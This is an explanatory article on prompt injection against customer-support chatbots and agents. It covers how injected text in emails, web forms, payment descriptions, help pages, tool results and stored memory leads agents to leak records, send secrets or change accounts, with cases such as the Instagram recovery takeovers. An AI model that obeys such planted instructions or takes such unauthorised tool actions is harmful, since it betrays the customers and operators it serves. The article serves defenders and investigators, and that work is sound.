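# Prompt injection against customer-facing chatbots and agents: how it works, how to detect it and how to report it

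## Why a chatbot can take a stranger's text as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text comes next. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as though it came from someone entitled to give instructions. The text can be a chat message, an email, a product review or a line in a web form. The attacker does not have to break into any system and needs little technical skill.

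Companies with customer-facing chatbots have particular reason to worry about this, because a support chatbot takes in text from people its operator (the organisation that deploys it) has never met. If the chatbot can only reply with text, the worst outcome is usually an embarrassing screenshot. But many chatbots can now look up orders, change the email address on an account or issue refunds. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, lists refunds for lost orders among its everyday examples. When injected text triggers such an action, the result is an unauthorised tool action, meaning that the software does something for a person who had no right to it, or something the operator's rules did not allow.

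### How a chatbot answers one message

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop types "Where is my order 4417?" The shop's application, which is ordinary software, receives the message and assembles an input for the model. The input begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The shop's instructions might tell the model to help customers politely, to look up orders when asked, and never to change an account until the customer has confirmed a code. The application also includes descriptions of the tools the model may use, followed by the customer's question. It may also search the shop's help pages and paste in a passage about delivery times. Text added this way is called retrieved content.

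The model can only produce output, so to look up an order in the database it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here the request is for an order lookup with the number 4417. The application runs the lookup and sends the model a second input, which contains everything in the first input plus the tool call and its result. The model can then write "Your order left the warehouse on Tuesday" or make another tool call. According to OpenAI, this loop can repeat as many times as the task requires.

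The operator's code carries out every action and can block any of them. But the tool result goes back into the same input as the operator's instructions, so the model can take text in the result as an instruction.

### One sequence, with labels

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a chat model is still a program that continues a sequence of tokens. The application may store the system prompt, the question and the order record as separate messages, but software joins them into one sequence before the model processes them. Special control tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is. In OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models, every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool.

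Control tokens mark a line between instructions and data, but nothing enforces it. They are more tokens in the sequence, and the model has learned from training examples what sort of text tends to follow them. Hugging Face shows two models descended from the same base model that use different markers for the same roles. If the application leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. Databases and operating systems treat their boundaries quite differently.

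In the shoe shop example, the order record has a free-text delivery note that an outside seller who trades through the shop can fill in. Most notes are about leaving parcels with neighbours or on porches, but one seller writes a sentence telling the chatbot to replace the email address on the customer's account. The model's second input now contains, in one sequence, the operator's rule about account changes, the customer's innocent question and the seller's sentence. The model will probably ignore the seller's sentence, since providers train models to treat tool results as information, but this learned tendency can fail. If it does, the model's next output is a tool call that changes the email address, and the application will run it unless the operator's code itself checks for the confirmation.

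In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly role labels affect the way models represent text. They put identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then took messages from 200 real chatbot conversations and relabelled the users' text as tool output. If the label had decided how the models represented this text, the classifier would have identified it as tool output. Instead, it gave "user" an average probability of between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" no more than 20%. In the four models they examined, the way a text was written had more effect than its label.

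Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, goes somewhat further than the evidence when he reads the paper as confirmation that models cannot tell privileged text from untrusted text. The four models were of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and Ye and colleagues leave open how larger models behave and whether different training could help models separate the two kinds of text more cleanly.

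### Direct and indirect injection

The seller's delivery note is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker places it in content that the chatbot later reads. In a direct prompt injection, the person talking to the chatbot types it. A customer who does this usually wants something from the operator, such as a discount or a refund. An indirect injection may instead harm the customer, who asked an ordinary question and saw nothing odd in the chat.

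Direct injection came to public notice first. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a sentence and obeyed it instead. The model did this even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain trick directions. A day later Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though a Twitter user had already used the phrase that May. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to disclose its instructions and threaten the president.

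In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the person typing. They built working attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications that ran on GPT-4. Text on a web page that was invisible to human visitors could steer an assistant reading the page for them. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and showed that injected text could control whether and how an application called other services. In a support chatbot, those services are the order and refund systems.

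### What is not prompt injection

Willison (2024) complains that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Jailbreaking means defeating the safety rules built into the model itself, such as a refusal to help make illegal drugs. Willison's definition of prompt injection, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by its developer. However, the AI threat catalogues published by OWASP and MITRE, which many security teams work from, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*.

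The narrower definition is more useful for an operator, because a refund can go to the wrong person without breaking any of the model provider's safety rules. The tool is meant to send refunds, so a model that always refuses harmful requests about drugs and weapons can still send one to a thief.

Some well-known chatbot embarrassments look alike from outside and had different causes. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer who had asked it to, which is closest to jailbreaking, although DPD, as Gregory (2024), in *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, reported, blamed an error in a system update. A month earlier a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website had typed a new objective into its chatbot and obtained its "agreement" to sell a car for $1, a case in the AI Incident Database that counts as direct injection. Air Canada's chatbot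 made an ordinary error, with no attacker anywhere: it told a bereaved customer that they could claim a reduced fare after booking, which the airline did not allow, and in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the airline had to pay $812.02. (Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model at all.)

All of these chatbots only produced text, and the dealer never honoured the $1 sale. Mild cases like these continue. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes a restaurant chain's support agent answering programming questions.

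### The database flaw that engineers learned to fix

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar flaw that affected websites for years. SQL is the language applications use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting whatever the visitor typed, such as a username, into it. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username and add their own command, which the database will run even if it deletes the table of users.

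Programmers have a complete remedy, the parameterised query. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the username separately. The database always handles the username as a value and never as part of the command, so the programmer does not have to guess what attackers will type.

In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate slots and that injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

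In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the two differ in whether the system separates instructions from data. In a database, instructions are things the engine does and data is what it stores or uses in a query, so a fix can restore the separation between them. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. Engineers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the data for it, or screen incoming text for attacks, but these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. An operator who cannot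 tolerate the remaining risk should consider whether a language model suits the job.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few had protection. It took about a decade of breaches for programmers to change their habits. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for their benefit.

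The phrase comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper in which Hardy tells a nearly true story about a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a system folder and had permission to write there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler was using authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to keep the two apart.

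A support chatbot is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The operator gives it tools, the customer gives it a request, and the seller's delivery note, which has no authority, arrives in the same sequence of text. Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the program to write to it, so that the compiler would use the customer's permission for the customer's output. This remedy doesn't carry over to a language model, because nobody can rewrite one so that each word it produces draws on the authority of one particular speaker.

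Developers can still apply part of this remedy in the software around the model. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in a parameter that the application already knows. For example, if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the code, rather than the model, should supply the order number to the refund tool. OpenAI offers this as general good practice, but it also prevents injected text from changing which order the shop refunds. The text might still trigger the refund.

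A stricter rule, which David C quotes from an exchange on social media, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Once the model has read the seller's note, it could do only what a seller may do, so it could not change a customer's email address. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit" what AI agents can do. A shoe shop's chatbot would lose its account tools whenever it opened an order record, and the shop might not find it worth buying.

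### No guarantee, but perhaps a low rate

One can accept all of this and still think the danger is modest. Human clerks have no equivalent of parameterised queries either, yet most would not hand over money just because a letter told them to. Providers can train models to resist attacks, and operators can add screening, checks in code and customer confirmation, so that an attack has to get past several defences. On this view, the lack of a guarantee matters less than the failure rate, which can be very small.

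When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in web pages, five of the six models they tested followed them at most 2% of the time, and the sixth did so 26% of the time. An attack they designed themselves raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. They suspect that models resist familiar attacks largely by recognising them. If so, a good score against old attacks is a poor guide to how a model will handle new ones. Relying on recognition also causes problems in customer service, because a model that refuses anything resembling a hijacked refund will also refuse some honest customers.

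In May 2025 Anthropic reported that added safeguards had raised the share of injection attacks that its Claude Opus 4 model withstood from 71% to 89%. Willison answered that in application security 99% is a failing grade. The arithmetic supports Willison's view wherever attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is about 63%. That risk could be acceptable for a chatbot that can only report delivery dates, but probably not for one that issues refunds. An operator cannot work out a given chatbot's attack success rate from the architecture alone. Someone has to measure it against attackers who are free to change their approach when the first one fails.

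## The routes by which untrusted text reaches a customer chatbot

To measure a chatbot's exposure, the operator first needs a list of the places where outsiders can write text that the model will read. The list tends to be longer than the operator expects, because many of those places are older than the chatbot. The shoe shop, for example, added delivery notes to its order records to tell couriers where to leave parcels. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) reports that Rich Harang of Nvidia gave developers a rule for drawing up such a list at a security conference that year: "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it."

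The routes differ in who can add text to them, when the model reads that text, whom an attack harms and what the attack leaves in the trace, the linked log of one conversation from the inputs to the effects of each tool call. The evidence also varies by route, and most published cases are demonstrations, in which security researchers find a flaw, report it and publish after the fix. A demonstration shows that a route can work, but criminals may still prefer easier ways to steal.

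### Chat messages and uploaded files

Anyone who can open the chat window can write to the model, often without logging in, and the model reads the message immediately. An attack usually harms the operator, but if the chatbot's tools can access other people's records, the attacker may get them too. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, from the security company Tenable, describes a test booking agent that the company's researchers made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. They asked it in plain words for several reservation numbers, and it returned other customers' card details.

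Criminals have used the chat route on a large scale at least once. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. According to Krebs on Security (2026), hackers posted a video in which one of them asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, and the assistant sent a password reset code to that address. The Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach from 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it.

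It is doubtful that this was prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified, since the attackers had simply asked for what they wanted. According to CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20,000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked* (2026), Meta said that the recovery tool had worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Either way, the case shows that criminals will target a support chatbot that can change accounts, but it is much weaker evidence of how well injected instructions work.

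In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews found that a single chat message could make Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, write a reply containing code that a web browser would run instead of displaying. When the conversation passed to a human support agent, the code ran in the agent's browser too and sent out their session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep someone logged in. (The AI Incident Database carries the text of the Cybernews report.) Fisher (2025) explains in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* that a thief could have used those cookies to enter the support system as the employee and read customers' chats. Fisher found no sign that criminals had done so, and Lenovo fixed the flaw.

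Half of that failure had little to do with language models. As with SQL injection, programmers have long known how to stop software from running a stranger's text as code. Lenovo's support software seems to have skipped those protections for text from its own chatbot.

An uploaded file looks like part of the chat, but the customer who uploads it often didn't write it. For example, a customer may upload an emailed invoice to their bank's chatbot and ask for help paying it. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a test of this on the firm's own business bank. The researchers made an invoice containing text hidden from human readers. When they asked the chatbot to add the payee named in the invoice, its reply ran as code inside their banking session. The victim of such an attack is the customer. The log should include both the file and the text that software extracted from it, because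 an investigator who only opens the invoice won't see the hidden text.

### Support emails and tickets

Anyone who knows a support email address can write to it. If an agent answers the mailbox on its own, the model reads each email soon after it arrives, so an attacker can time the attack and doesn't need an employee to make a mistake.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated this in the summer of 2025. Microsoft had publicised a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Zenity built a replica and connected it to a test copy of Salesforce, a widely used customer-records system. Zenity researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat then sent the agent a series of emails that looked like customer queries. According to SC Media, the agent replied with a list of its data sources and tools, and then with the account records. *Copilot Studio Agent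 Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) called Zenity's report sobering, although its author distrusts security companies' reports because so many are overhyped.

Mitchell (2025) points out in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the records came from a test system, so no real customer lost any data. Microsoft blocked the particular injection and paid Zenity $8,000. The team's summary, *Pwn the Enterprise*, adds that the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet. That figure counts agents that an outsider can find, some of which may have little worth stealing, but it has since circulated as a count of agents that remain open to attack.

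Text from an email can also reach software that reads support tickets, because many companies turn support emails into tickets automatically. In another Zenity demonstration, a support email became a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work. A developer then asked an AI coding assistant to look through the tickets, and the assistant collected passwords and keys from the developer's computer and sent them to the attacker. The ticket had lost its provenance, the record of where a text came from and who could have written it, and the developer had no reason to think a stranger had written it. The original email usually remains in the mail system, but an investigator can find it only if the ticket still refers to it.

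An email's sender can also be forged. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe research for which companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards. Forging the sender's identity was one of the routes that worked. An agent that treats the sender's address as proof of identity may give one customer's data to someone else.

### Public web forms

A form on a company's website usually accepts text from anyone, with no login. The text stays in a database until an employee asks an agent to process the new entries, or an automatic process triggers the agent. The attack may therefore happen days after the attacker submitted the form. It runs in a trusted user's session, with that user's access to customer records.

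In April 2026 Capsule Security published two flaws of this kind. One affected Copilot Studio agents that processed submissions to forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. The other affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, when it handled a form where potential buyers leave their contact details. In both cases the agents treated a stranger's form entry as trusted instructions, according to CSO, a trade publication that saw the findings early. The injected text could make the agent send customer data out by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Salesforce have patched their products.

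Capsule's findings are best read as demonstrations, though sources disagree about whether anyone used these flaws for real theft. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a technical record of the Microsoft flaw, lists Microsoft's own status for it as "Not Exploited". The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classifies the case as one in which attackers exploited the flaws. But that classification was generated by software and appears to count the researchers' tests as attacks.

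Other researchers had already found similar flaws in Salesforce's products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* covers ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found in how Agentforce handled the same sort of form. Salesforce fixed it by restricting which web addresses the agent could use. Zenity had also shown that an entry in a public support-case form could hijack Einstein, Salesforce's assistant for employees, when a sales representative asked about open cases. The assistant replaced every contact's email address so that customers' correspondence would go to the attacker. In all, three teams reached Salesforce's AI products through public forms, and patching one injection did not close that route.

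Forms leave good evidence because the database keeps the entry and its submission time. Connecting the entry to the damage is harder, because a log of the harmful session would show an employee asking a normal question and an agent changing records under that employee's name.

### Help pages and community comments

A support chatbot searches a knowledge base of help pages, which a program called a crawler collects and splits into passages. Employees write most of these pages. If the crawler also collects posts from a community forum, anyone with a forum account can add text that the chatbot treats as company information. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that user-written help pages were a workable route for untrusted text.

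The model reads such a passage whenever a question matches it, so one comment can affect many customers, each of whom will see an answer that seems to come from the company. The comment's writer can delete it afterwards. Unless the application saved a copy of the passage when the model read it, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened.

### Injections on the open web

Chatbots that search the web read pages that anyone could have written. This is also the only route where researchers have measured real injections on a large scale, because they can download web pages and check them.

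In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. The researchers looked for phrases typical of injections, used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each suspicious text, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, requests to AI summarisers, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems off a site. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked to Google like crude experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google gave no counts.

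*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, or about one page in 100,000. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses (about half of one Common Crawl snapshot) and a few thousand results from two internet-scanning services. The sites' own operators wrote about 80% of the injections, mostly to disrupt or identify AI systems or to stop them from reusing content. Comments and other user contributions accounted for 1.4%. Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets, and 157 tried to make a system run commands. Customer-support agents were the main target of both groups.

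The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that had been asked to summarise the page. Small models that received the page as plain text obeyed the injections 8% of the time, the highest rate of any group. Larger models and models given fuller versions of the page obeyed less often, partly because some models failed altogether on the longer inputs. However, summarising a page is a low-risk task, and the models had no tools to misuse.

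Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for more malicious injections. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes a dozen live examples from the company's own monitoring. Some pages contained instructions for a visiting agent to buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Attempts to cause an unauthorised transaction made up 6.2% of the injections in its data, while 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output. One scam advertisement contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, which Unit 42 believes is the first reported case of its kind. The report calls these attacks "actively weaponized", but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in use.

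People do plant injections on the web, but most are crude and few are after customer data. This should give an operator only limited reassurance, because someone who wants to rob one shop's customers has no reason to post instructions on a public page and wait for the shop's chatbot to find them. They can use the shop's own forms, mailbox or order records, none of which appear in Common Crawl. Criminals' interest may also be growing. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they are developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

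### Profile fields and payment descriptions

Customer records contain many short fields that people outside the company filled in, such as names, delivery notes and bank transfer messages. The model reads these fields when it looks up a record, which it may do to answer even a routine customer question.

The clearest example comes from bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Blue41 found when it tested the AI assistant in bunq's app. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions for the assistant in the payment description. The bank's own systems then place the text in the victim's transaction history, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything else.

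Later, the victim opens the app and asks to see recent transactions. The assistant fetches the records, including the two-cent transfer, and adds them to the model's input. The model follows the instructions in the transfer's description and replies with what looks like a request from the bank to confirm the victim's identity again, but leads to the attacker. The message can mention real payments because the assistant has access to the victim's account data.

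The harm in this attack came from a phishing message that appeared in the bank's own app, in reply to the customer's own question, where few people would doubt it. No tool moved any money. Bunq's injection filters missed the text because, read by itself, it resembled an ordinary payment description. Blue41 and bunq discussed withholding descriptions that aren't needed to answer a question, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers and watching for unusual output. They then tested the measures bunq adopted and found that the attack no longer worked. This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme mention no real victims.

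A second bank had a similar problem a few months later. Positive Security, which also ran the invoice test, placed text in the references of two one-cent transfers and got the chatbot's answer to run as code in the account holder's session. The evidence is a little weaker because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in their own chat message, which a real victim would not do. The bank at first thought users could exploit the flaw only against themselves. It fixed the flaw within hours of acknowledging the report.

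An attack delivered by bank transfer is unusually easy to trace because the record names the sending account. That may deter some people, though thieves often use accounts in other people's names. An attack placed in a free-text field of a shop's customer profile is harder to trace, because many systems keep only the latest version of the field and the attacker can restore the original text afterwards.

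### Results from outside tools

Some chatbots retrieve information from other companies' services, such as a courier's tracking system or a site that collects reviews. Anyone who can add text to one of these services can use it to pass instructions to the model. The text arrives in the middle of a task, when the model is choosing its next action, so it could influence that choice.

Public evidence for this route comes mostly from general assistants. At the same conference, Zenity showed that an attacker who knew only a person's email address could take control of that person's ChatGPT if it was connected to Google Drive. The assistant searched the victim's files for secret keys and sent the keys out. OpenAI has since blocked the injection. In a support chatbot, an injection could harm the customer or the operator, depending on what the next tool call does. An investigator can explain that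 call only if the operator's log contains the full result from the outside service, because the service may return something different when queried again.

### Stored memory

An assistant with memory saves notes from one conversation and reads them in later ones. It normally writes the notes itself, from whatever is in its input. An attacker who reaches the model once, by any of the other routes, may therefore leave an instruction that stays in its notes after the conversation ends. Zenity did this with ChatGPT, which afterwards recommended malicious software to a user who had asked for programming help.

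Businesses already do something milder for marketing. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts in actual use, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that try to bias AI assistants' later recommendations. In customer service, a note planted in a chatbot's memory would harm the same customer repeatedly if each customer has a separate memory, and could harm every customer if they share one. The note is easy to find, but its origin is hard to trace unless the software recorded which conversation produced it and what text the model was processing at the time.

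### Checks for each route

Text detectors can screen text from all of these routes, and permission checks in the operator's code limit the effects of injected text from any of them. The table lists further checks that each suit a single route.

| Route | Who can write there | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Anyone who can open the chat | Take the customer's identity from the login, never from the message; stop browsers from running the chatbot's replies as code, on employees' screens too |
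| Uploaded files | The customer, or whoever sent them the file | Ask the customer to confirm details taken from the file; keep the file and the extracted text |
| Support emails and tickets | Anyone with the address, possibly under a false name | Require a login before any account change; keep the "written by an outsider" label when copying text into a ticket |
| Public web forms | Anyone, usually without a login | Limit the length and format of each field; let the agent send email only to approved addresses |
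| Knowledge base | Employees, and forum users if the crawler includes the forum | Index only pages that employees control; store each passage as the model read it |
| Open web pages | Anyone with a website | Restrict searches to chosen sites; give the model no account tools while it reads |
| Profile fields and payment descriptions | Customers, sellers, anyone who can send a payment | Leave the field out unless the question requires it; restrict links in replies; keep earlier versions |
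| Results from outside tools | The outside company and its users | Pass on only the fields the task needs; log the full result |
| Stored memory | The model, from anything it has read | Save nothing from third-party text; record the source of each note; let customers see and delete notes |

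## How injected text becomes an unauthorised tool action

All of these routes put text into the model's input, but that text cannot move money by itself. Every attack on a tool also has to pass through code that the operator controls.

### From a proposed call to a finished action

Suppose the seller's delivery note at the shoe shop has worked. The model writes a call to the tool that changes a customer's email address and fills in an address the seller chose. The account hasn't changed yet. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the simplest possible agent in a few lines of pseudocode, which has no step that can refuse a call.

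A model may propose a bad tool call because of injected text, because a customer persuaded it to, or because it misread an honest request. Costa and colleagues point out that models make needless calls even when all the text they receive is trustworthy. A check that blocks a wrong refund after the model proposes it works regardless of the cause.

Next, the application completes the call. It needs a customer number to identify the account to change, and it can take that number from the customer's login or from the model. If the model supplies the number, anyone who can influence the model can choose whose account to change.

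A permission check should then run, but it may be missing or check the wrong thing. If it checks only whether the chatbot may change email addresses, the call will always pass, because changing them is one of the chatbot's jobs. This is the same flaw as in Hardy's compiler. A less obvious mistake is to give the tool a parameter such as "identity confirmed" and let the model fill it in. The call passes if the field is "true", but that value rests only on the model's reading of a conversation that an attacker may have written.

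Last, the backend, which is the system that holds the accounts or the money, acts on the request. A backend built for employees may rely on them to check the caller's identity. When a chatbot replaces the employees, its requests arrive in the same form, so the backend carries them out even though nobody has checked who the caller is.

### Four questions to ask of any action

To decide whether a particular tool call was unauthorised, an investigator or a programmer can ask four questions:

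1. Who is asking, and how does the software know?
2. Whose account, money or data does the action affect?
3. Where did each parameter come from?
4. Does a rule or a valid confirmation allow the action?

For example, a logged-in customer reports that an €80 pair of boots never arrived, picks the order from a menu and gets €80 back on the card used to pay. The refund is authorised because the login identifies the customer, the order is theirs, and the shop's rule allows refunds for parcels the courier lists as lost, as this one is. The parameters also come from the right places: the order number from the menu, and the amount and card from the shop's payment record. If the model had taken the amount from a note written by the seller, the refund would be unauthorised because of where that parameter came from.

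The customer may also be lying about the boots. If the shop's rule is to take customers at their word for orders under €100, the refund is still an authorised action. The shop then has an ordinary fraud problem, which defences against injection will not solve.

In the seller's address change, the customer is logged in to their own account, so a check that the account belongs to the logged-in customer will pass. But the new address came from a seller, who has no authority over that account, and the customer never entered a confirmation code. An operator who relies only on the ownership check will miss this attack and any other indirect injection that runs in the victim's session and changes the victim's account.

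Now suppose a genuine customer asks the chatbot to email a transcript of the chat to their accountant and types in the accountant's address. Whether the action is authorised depends on the shop's rule about sending transcripts to addresses that are not on file, and the shop may never have written one. If the rule forbids it, the action is unauthorised even though the customer wanted it and there was no attack. The transcript may also contain someone else's data, such as the seller's phone number from the order record. If the visitor gave only an order number and never logged in, the shop doesn't know who is asking and should not send the transcript at all.

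### The Instagram takeovers

Identity is hardest to establish during account recovery, because people who need to recover an account have lost their usual way of proving who they are. Meta began to give this work to a chatbot in late 2025, when *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (Meta, 2025) announced a test of an AI support assistant and a recovery process better at recognising a user's usual device and "familiar locations". In March, Meta (2026) released the assistant widely and promised it would resolve account problems "from start to finish", including password resets. Its help for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram started with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

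Krebs on Security describes the hackers' video, in which the attacker first used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from near the victim's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset and opened the chat, where the assistant sent a one-time code to the attacker's email address. A news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) adds that the attacker typed the code into the chat and the assistant then displayed a button for resetting the password. Entering the code proved only that the attacker could read the attacker's own email.

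The purpose of the VPN is less certain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* concluded that the assistant relied on the user's location, but Meta has not explained this. In its March announcement, Meta had described newer AI systems that could detect a takeover when someone logged in from a new location and then changed the password. An attacker who seemed to be in the victim's town would not appear to be logging in from a new location.

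Meta explained in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026), that the system should have compared the email address the requester supplied with the one on the account, and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it sent a password-reset link anyway. That single comparison in code would have stopped the reset. The action was unauthorised on all four questions: a stranger was asking, the account belonged to someone else, the stranger had supplied the address, and no rule allowed the reset.

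People were discussing the method on the messaging service Telegram in late March, according to findings by the blog CyberSec Guru that The Decoder reported. That was weeks before 17 April, the start date in Maine's listing. Meta discovered the problem only on 31 May, the day word began to spread across several Telegram channels. That weekend, pro-Iranian images appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Meta did not tell Nebraska how it discovered the problem, but the timing suggests that the publicity alerted it. The hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, which the publicity would have made harder to profit from.

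Meta says it disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links the faulty code had produced. It also made the owners of affected accounts pass a security check before they could log in again. On Monday, 1 June, its spokesman Andy Stone announced the issue was resolved. But more users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

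Those later reports are hard to interpret. Some owners may not have noticed a weekend theft until Tuesday, and people who sell stolen usernames have reasons to boast. If the tool was off from 31 May, a new takeover on 2 June would have needed another method. CyberSec Guru described a second possible method, apparently through Facebook, that was still open when it published.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, seems to have protected the accounts that used it. Meta says attackers could log in after a reset only if the owner had not turned it on. The hackers said the same about their method, and they had no obvious reason to help Meta. But some victims reported takeovers that bypassed it, according to CPO Magazine. Meta's figure of 20,225 people cannot resolve the dispute, because Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication.

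*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, put the number of hacked accounts at "at least 20,225", but Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. Meta at first resisted the term "data breach", arguing that nobody had broken into its systems. TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit* reports that Meta was notifying state attorneys general by 5 June and planned to start notifying users on 19 June.

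### Was the chatbot at fault?

Meta's claim that the support tool "worked properly" is true only if "tool" means the chatbot alone, because the recovery service as a whole gave accounts to strangers. Meta locates the bug in "a separate code path", which would put the failure in the permission check. If Meta is right, training the model to resist injection better would have made no difference. A filter for injected instructions would not have helped either, because the attacker's message was a polite request for a service that the assistant offered.

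Willison hardly counts the case as prompt injection, but he reaches a similar conclusion. He advises against connecting a support bot to the recovery process in a way that lets one request take over an account.

Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, is more pessimistic. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. In his view, chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

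This claim fits what is known about persuading models through prompt injection, but it goes too far when applied to the Instagram attack. Checking the requested email address against the one on the account blocks every reset to an unknown address, no matter what the attacker writes. One of Schneier's readers said much the same in the comments, arguing that the function that sends reset emails should only accept addresses that the owner had already set securely.

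Schneier's objection is stronger for users who have lost their old email account as well as their password. A strict check turns these users away. To help them, Meta has to weigh other evidence, such as the selfie video it accepts as an optional proof of identity. If a chatbot weighs that evidence, an attacker can try to persuade the chatbot.

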